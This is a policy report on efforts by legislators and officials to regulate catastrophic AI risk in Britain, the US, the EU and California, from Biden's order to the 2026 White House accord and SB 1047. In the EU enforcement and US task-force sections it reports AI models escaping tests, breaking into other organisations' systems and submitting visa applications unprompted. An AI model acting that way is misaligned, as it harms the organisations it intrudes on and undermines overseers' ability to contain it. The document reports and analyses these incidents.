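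Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 UK lawmakers supported the campaign in July 2026, and described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, as its leader. Of the 125 who had signed by early May, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 belonged to the devolved legislatures. Those 93 made up well under a tenth of the two Houses. Signing also requires little of a politician, so it makes the signatories supporters rather than champions.

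Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, went further and introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. It would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, written with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, had the same purpose and would also restrict the precursors to superintelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham in support of Sobel's bill. The government said the bill was the wrong approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law, and such bills almost never pass without the government's help.

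Other parliamentarians have asked for regulation rather than a ban. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new body to oversee the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, led a Commons debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the chamber's first on the subject, although Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced a debate led by Lake for 26 October.

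The most substantial proposals came from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne. Its November report identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model for testing or to halt a deployment, the lack of a duty to report incidents, and too little protection for whistleblowers. The committee also found insufficient controls on how companies train and use models internally before release, a stage that the Bletchley testing agreement barely touched. It proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, among other remedies. Byrne has a stronger claim to be a champion than most of ControlAI's signatories, since he has a committee, a detailed programme and regular chances to question the prime minister.

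None of this has produced a law. Mediation theory predicts roughly this result when legislative allies lack a friendly gatekeeper. In Britain the government is the gatekeeper, because it controls most of the Commons timetable. The campaign has won attention, though, and ministers now have to explain repeatedly why there is no bill.

### What Burnham's government plans

At the hearing on 30 November, Burnham told MPs that humans must stay in control of AI and set out four principles for an international agreement. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Under the fourth principle, "AI for good", developers would keep powerful tools away from bad actors. Burnham wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester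 Compact" on AI safety. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

Britain plans to wait for international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December, Reynolds told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law on frontier AI. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). Days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

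Reynolds's worry is reasonable. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and, as Constantin noted, officials fear that the institute might lose its early access to US models if Britain creates a new regulator. Byrne replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Who is right depends on whether the companies would give up British customers, or the institute's free expert testing, to avoid a legal duty to do what several of them already do voluntarily. The EU has taken that risk, but it has a much larger market to bargain with. Sunak's agreement with the companies has become an argument against the law that was supposed to follow it.

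The closest thing to legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October. It would bring data centres under cyber security rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan has said ministers are considering changes to cover loss-of-control risks, for instance by having near misses identified and reported. The government has so far promised only one amendment, which would commit it to reviewing whether the rules should cover its own services. The bill mostly regulates organisations that might be attacked, so even a strengthened version would have little effect on frontier model developers.

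## US presidents and executive officials, from Biden's order to the 2026 White House accord

Joe Biden could not use a legislative majority to pass an AI law in 2023, an option Rishi Sunak had but chose not to take. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives and no frontier-model bill was close to passing in either chamber, so Biden's officials relied on powers that a president can use without Congress. Donald Trump used the same powers to cancel much of their work in January 2025, and in 2026 his administration brought parts of it back in a weaker form.

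### What a president can do alone

An executive order is a written instruction to federal agencies. Its authority comes from the Constitution or an existing law, so a president can impose duties on private companies only where a statute allows it. An order can't provide new money, and the next president can cancel it without a vote.

Regulations that an agency writes under an executive order are harder to revoke than the order itself, because the agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and be ready to defend its reasons in court. Making a regulation requires much the same process, so a president who starts late in a term may leave behind only a draft.

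Presidents can also ask companies for promises. AI developers have a reason to agree, since they want good relations with a government that buys their products and could investigate them. Nobody can enforce such a promise directly, although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, could pursue a company that misled the public about keeping it.

### Biden's commitments and Executive Order 14110

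Biden began by seeking promises from AI companies. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse. They also agreed to guard against theft of their model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments had no deadlines, and no agency was assigned to check them.

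Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October. Its text, reprinted as *House Document 118-75*, sets out eight principles, the first of which is that AI must be safe and secure. Most of the order deals with other subjects, including privacy, discrimination and jobs.

The main catastrophic-risk provision in Biden's order was a reporting rule. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training or planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. They had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of its safety tests, including tests for help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The order gave the government no power to stop a model. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the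 leading model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the rule mainly concerned models that nobody had yet built.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from companies about industries important to national defence. Some Republicans argued that Biden was stretching an emergency law to supervise ordinary software development. They had a point about the law's original purpose, but demanding information is one of the milder powers it grants, and no court ruled on the question. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

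Several appointed officials did most of the work on Biden's order. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, helped write it. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden, led the parts on competition, privacy and workers. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was responsible for the reporting rule and the new testing institute, and argued for both to companies and foreign governments. All three fit this report's definition of a champion, but none held an elected office from which to defend the policy after January 2025.

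### A safety institute without a statute

On 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened, the administration announced a US AI Safety Institute. Raimondo placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate. Kelly became the institute's director in February 2024. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

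Congress allowed the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for 2024, much less than the UK institute's budget. Members of both parties introduced bills to give it a permanent legal basis, but none passed. The institute therefore depended on the next commerce secretary's support.

### What Trump revoked and what survived

Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. The reporting rule lapsed at once, along with the unfinished regulation. Three days later, in a second order, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to drop whatever stood in the way of American AI leadership. Much of Biden's order had already run its course by then, since it consisted largely of instructions to publish reports or guidance by set dates.

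The institute survived, though Kelly left in February. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said the government would no longer use security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The administration's AI Action Plan in July put innovation ahead of guardrails (FedScoop, *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*). But it also assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

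CAISI continued much of the institute's work. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, a process that began under the Biden administration.

The voluntary part of Biden's policy outlasted the compulsory part. The reporting duty depended entirely on the order, whereas the institute could use powers and staff that NIST already had. Trump's officials also wanted the testing for their own purposes, once they could describe it as national security and drop the word "safety". The end of the reporting duty fits the prediction that executive orders fade when their backers leave, but the survival of CAISI, like that of the British institute, fits less well with the claim that lasting gains need a statute.

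### The order that Trump cancelled, then signed

In spring 2026, new AI models could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own and at scale. According to Mondaq, two of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, prompted the administration to change its thinking. Officials drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily give the government early access to such models for up to 90 days.

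Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review would turn into a licensing system. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China, adding, "I really thought that could have been a blocker" (The Daily Signal, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*).

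Both the industry and the administration were split over the order. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against it, according to Semafor, and they found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. OpenAI supported it, as reportedly did a group of officials that included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Outside government, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had written to him days earlier asking for mandatory testing, a much stronger measure than the one he cancelled.

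Twelve days later Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409. PPC Land notes that there was no livestream or public ceremony. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR Group identified two notable changes from the May draft. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary gained a role in consultations.

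Biden's rule was compulsory and used a public compute threshold. Under the published text of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A capability-based test is better suited to a period when developers can do more with less computation. But outsiders can't check where the threshold is, and the test doesn't count a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing or pre-approval requirement.

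Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed the policy but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", as O'Brien (2026) reported. His criticism is fair about the idea of government review, but Biden's order never set up a pre-release testing period.

### From "hoax" to accord in 15 days

In early September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Both companies had also disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 14 September Trump responded on Truth Social, calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", like the investigations and impeachments of his first term. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them (post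 linked in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

On 29 September he hosted some of those leaders at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI.) The other signatories were the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk, whose company xAI is part of SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, each company should have four layers of control:

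- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. This brings the accord closer to addressing loss of control than Executive Order 14409, which concentrates on cyber defence. The accord also covers training, a stage governments have been able to see very little of.

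The accord creates no legal duties, though according to its text, laws may make sense later. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They note that the companies were already doing some of what the accord calls for or had promised to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

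Over those 15 days Trump became more willing to be seen doing something about safety, but he had not been persuaded to restrain the industry. Earlier on the day of the meeting he said he would never stifle the technology, and he used the meeting to promote data centres.

### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to handle AI policy. Its brief included preventing "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, formerly of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

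After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, the task force, which had not yet adopted a charter, told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification, but they had no new law to punish it with.

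On 15 October the group adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The group also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and other incidents. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

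The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than Biden's 2023 commitments, since an outsider can see in January whether a company has named an auditor. They are much less useful for judging the quality of the audit. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

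### Did Trump's administration have a champion?

On this subject, Trump is better described as a gatekeeper than a champion. His consent became easier to get, but a champion also has to put political effort into the measure. Trump cancelled a voluntary order after a phone call, dismissed the danger as a hoax, and then accepted promises that did not put him at odds with the industry. A literal reading of the rule for counting champions would still include him, because he convened the companies and signed an accord that covers biological threats and the control of AI models.

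Below Trump, Bessent is the strongest candidate for a champion. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite reports that he played an "outsized" part in White House AI policy after Mythos and wanted the May order signed. He would qualify if he revived the order after Sacks's call, but the available accounts don't establish who changed Trump's mind between 21 May and 2 June. Clayton, Michael and Cairncross are carrying out work Trump assigned them. They could become champions if they press for something he doesn't already want, such as a law to back the accord.

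Events explain the record better than any one official does. The June order followed new hacking abilities, the accord followed break-ins by AI agents, and the task force's first directive followed the visa applications. Electoral pressure probably helped too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken between the "hoax" post and the accord, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good. The midterm elections were five weeks away. But political donations added pressure in the other direction. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

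The December deadlines are hard to explain by the elections alone, because they came a month after the vote. At the same meeting, officials and companies also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, which they said posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

In terms of mediation theory, an unfriendly executive made concessions without an organised challenger to force them. The concessions were about as small as they could be. Neither the June order nor the accord contains the mandatory tests requested in Bannon's letter, which came closest to a threat from voters Trump needs. The accord is not an executive order, so Trump or his successor could abandon it without signing anything.

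## European Parliament co-rapporteurs and the AI Act's systemic-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most advanced AI models to control the models' dangers, whereas companies can withdraw from the White House accord. The first draft of the Act did not contain these requirements. Two members of the European Parliament (MEPs), Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, led Parliament's side of the negotiations that produced them.

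### What a co-rapporteur does

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes almost all EU laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers represent the 27 member states, each decide what changes they want, and both must approve the final text. A rapporteur is the MEP who drafts Parliament's position, finds a majority for it and negotiates on Parliament's behalf. When two committees share a law, each appoints a co-rapporteur. Other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow the work and negotiate over it.

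The three institutions usually reach a deal in closed meetings called trilogues. The country holding the Council's six-month rotating presidency negotiates for all member states. The Commission is supposed to mediate, and its officials often write the compromise wording.

A co-rapporteur can't propose a law, but has an advantage over a British backbencher like Alex Sobel because EU governments can't pass the law without the European Parliament's approval.

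Benifei, an Italian from the Socialists and Democrats group, represented the committee on the internal market and consumer protection. Tudorache, a Romanian former interior minister from the liberal Renew Europe group, represented the committee on civil liberties and justice. He had already chaired a special committee on AI. Their two groups held about a third of Parliament's seats, so they had to win over other groups.

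### How the rules got into the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its intended use. Software for sorting job applications, for example, counted as high-risk. A model that can write essays, code and legal advice has no single intended use, and the proposal had no specific rules for such models.

The Council's position of December 2022 would have applied some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose AI, but left the Commission to settle the details later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week earlier, and over the next few months general-purpose models became the most prominent issue in the negotiations.

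In April 2023 Benifei, Tudorache and ten other MEPs working on the Act published an open letter responding to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, which had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The MEPs did not endorse a pause, but they promised rules designed for such models and asked the EU and US presidents to convene a global summit. Most of the Act deals with more ordinary matters of product safety and rights, so the letter is good evidence that the co-rapporteurs were concerned with powerful AI itself.

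Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It would have required every developer of a "foundation model", however small, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers would also have had to involve independent experts, test their models throughout their lifetime and register them in an EU database.

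Spain took over the Council presidency in July, and Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led the negotiations for the member states. By late October the negotiators broadly agreed on a tiered system, with stricter rules for the most capable models.

France, Germany and Italy nearly ended this agreement in November. At a meeting on 10 November their representatives opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's officials walked out. In a joint paper about a week later, the three governments proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. France and Germany also had their own AI companies to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral.

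The Commission then circulated a compromise that combined binding duties for the top tier with a code of practice. The last trilogue began on 6 December and lasted more than 35 hours over three days. Negotiators settled the model rules during the first night, then spent much of the remaining time on police use of facial recognition.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
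|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | All foundation models | All, but only through self-regulation | Documentation and copyright duties for most general-purpose models; risk duties for the top tier |
| **Controlling risks** | Binding duty | Codes of conduct | Binding duty, with a code of practice as one way to comply |
| **Independent experts** | Required | Not required | Left mostly to the code |
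| **Fines** | Yes | Not at first | Yes, after a delay |

Parliament dropped the database and the idea that every foundation model should carry risk duties. In return, it got binding rules for the strongest models, which the Commission could enforce centrally. Copyright holders also kept a right to see a public summary of each model's training data.

Parliament's own text had no tiers, and Spanish and Commission officials developed most of the final structure. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, also publicly defended binding rules and accused Mistral of lobbying for its own business rather than the general interest. Benifei and Tudorache probably contributed most by refusing to accept self-regulation when three of the EU's largest governments wanted it.

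They could refuse because the other side also needed a deal. Spain wanted one before its presidency ended in December, and both sides feared that the European elections in June 2024 would derail the law. The voting rules also helped them. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had nearly half the population but were one country short.

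This goes against the spirit of the prediction that a legislative ally facing an unfriendly gatekeeper gets only attention or diluted content. The content was diluted, but still stronger than anything a US president had obtained. However, the prediction assumes a lone ally, and the co-rapporteurs had a large majority and a veto behind them.

France held out for weeks after the deal, but the member states' ambassadors approved it unanimously on 2 February 2024. Parliament passed the final text on 13 March by 523 votes to 46.

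### What the Act requires

The basic tier covers general-purpose models. Commission guidelines define these as models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

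The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, capabilities and number of users.

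Article 55 of the Act gives developers in the upper tier four more duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, and loss of control among these risks.

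For example, suppose a company decides in 2027 to train a model as large as Meta's Llama 3.1, which had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is almost four times the threshold, so the company would have to take the following steps:

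1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts.
2. It can argue that this particular model is not dangerous enough to carry systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, all the duties apply.
3. It tests whether the model could, for instance, help a novice make a nerve agent, and adds safeguards if so.
4. It secures the model's weights against theft.
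5. After release, it reports serious incidents without undue delay and keeps its assessment up to date.

The company would still have to follow the systemic-risk rules if it published the model's weights for anyone to download. It would not need the Commission's permission to release the model. The Act relies on the developer's own assessment, which officials can check and challenge.

### The code of practice

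The four duties are broad, so the Act called for a code of practice to explain how developers could fulfil them. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners took part. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers in the upper tier. They must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model by the time it is released. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The chapter also requires evaluation by independent external evaluators in most cases, which restores some of what Parliament had given up in 2023.

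Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code and Meta did not. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now request information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. British MPs want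 several of these powers for their own government.

The first test of the systemic-risk rules came quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

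On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers in the upper tier, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and reminded them that Brussels could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

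OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that officials were asking, among other things, whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. The panel was holding a special meeting on loss of control and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

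Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesman would say only that officials were assessing the replies. Any fine could come much later. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and did not fine it until December 2025.

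The investigations could also fail on a point of law. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told reporters that the break-ins happened during such testing. But Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment. Whether the Act covers pre-market testing matters for loss of control, because a model might escape before its developer puts it on the market.

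Staffing and politics also constrain the AI Office. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 employees in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. President Trump had just accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wanted early use of the new powers, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. After four months, there have been many questions but no penalties.

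### What the digital omnibus left alone

The AI Omnibus, the package that postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, could also have postponed or weakened the rules for advanced models. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, had asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules.

The lawmakers did not delay the rules for advanced AI models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends nothing between Article 50 and Article 56, so the systemic-risk threshold, the power to designate models and the four duties are unchanged. Officially, the high-risk rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That argument was much weaker for advanced models, since the code of practice already existed and the AI Office was supervising their developers.

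The package made one change to the code. The Commission can no longer approve it through a formal legal act that gives it general validity across the EU, and must instead assess whether the code is adequate and publish the result. Developers can still rely on an adequate code, so the loss is fairly small.

In other ways the omnibus strengthened the AI Office. The office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, even if different firms in the same corporate group make the model and the system. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes exceptions, including for law enforcement and the courts. The lawmakers also called on the Commission to give the office enough permanent technical staff.

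So far, the systemic-risk rules fit the prediction that gains last when legislators put them in a statute and assign an agency to carry them out.

### Parliament's defenders after 2024

Tudorache did not stand in the 2024 election, which left Benifei as the only co-rapporteur still in Parliament. Benifei and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal elected that year, became co-chairs of a group of MEPs that monitors how the Commission implements the Act. McNamara also negotiated the omnibus for Parliament, alongside Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative.

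In March 2025 seven MEPs who had worked on the Act as rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs protested to Virkkunen about the third draft of the code. They objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The draft still required assessment of the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the MEPs were defending the whole agreement they had negotiated, and its provisions on catastrophic risk were the least threatened.

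Benifei spoke more directly about loss of control after the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

A co-rapporteur's authority largely ends when the law passes. MEPs can question Virkkunen and write letters, but they do not vote on the code or decide whom to investigate. They have more influence over funding, because Parliament and the Council jointly set the EU's budget. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees to help the AI Office enforce the rules. Those hires may do more for catastrophic-risk policy than another open letter, but they depend on the 2027 budget.

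### Does the Act burden Europe, or miss the danger?

Many European executives, and the French government in 2023, worried that the rules would hold back the few European companies able to compete with American ones. Small developers can't spread the cost of lawyers and safety testers over billions of users. This objection is serious for parts of the AI Act but weaker for the systemic-risk rules, because those apply to companies that can afford enormous training runs, and most such companies are American or Chinese. Mistral is the main European exception, and it signed the full code within weeks of asking for a pause.

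The appeal to European independence also lost some force in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some MEPs felt they had weakened the law for a European champion that was about to partner with Microsoft.

A more serious objection is that a fixed compute threshold misses efficiently trained models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, performed about as well as leading Western models on many tests, but its main training run used only about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the threshold. The threshold also covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, a lot for a small office to supervise.

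Defenders of the threshold reply that the Commission can designate an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3, and that developers can argue for exempting an outdated one. But designation requires officials to notice the model, test it and defend their decision against the developer's lawyers, while the threshold applies automatically. As training becomes more efficient, the rules will depend more on how many capable people the AI Office can hire and less on the threshold that negotiators chose in 2023.

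## Scott Wiener's two California bills and Governor Newsom's decisions

Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat in the California Senate, wrote two bills on catastrophic AI risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Wiener had less bargaining power than the European Parliament's negotiators, who could hold out for binding rules because EU laws need Parliament's approval, whereas Newsom could veto a bill that both chambers had passed. Because the two bills had the same author, governor and subject, comparing them helps show how the text affected Newsom's decisions, although other things also changed between 2024 and 2025.

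### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener was best known for laws to speed up housing construction. He published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that help write and promote it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation.

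SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A company that spent over $10 million modifying such a model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, would also have been responsible for the modified model. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar thresholds.

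Before training a model, a developer had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut down the training and every copy under its control;
- write and publish a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it.

The bill would have required developers to test, before release, whether a model could cause a "critical harm". It defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or conduct by the model that would be a crime if a human did it. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report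 safety incidents.

These duties rested on a general obligation to take "reasonable care", the standard in negligence law. The attorney general could sue if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent danger. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first offence, and 30% for repeat offences.

### Lobbying, amendments and votes

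Most of the industry opposed the bill, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Other opponents feared that developers would stop publishing model weights if they could be liable for what other people did with them.

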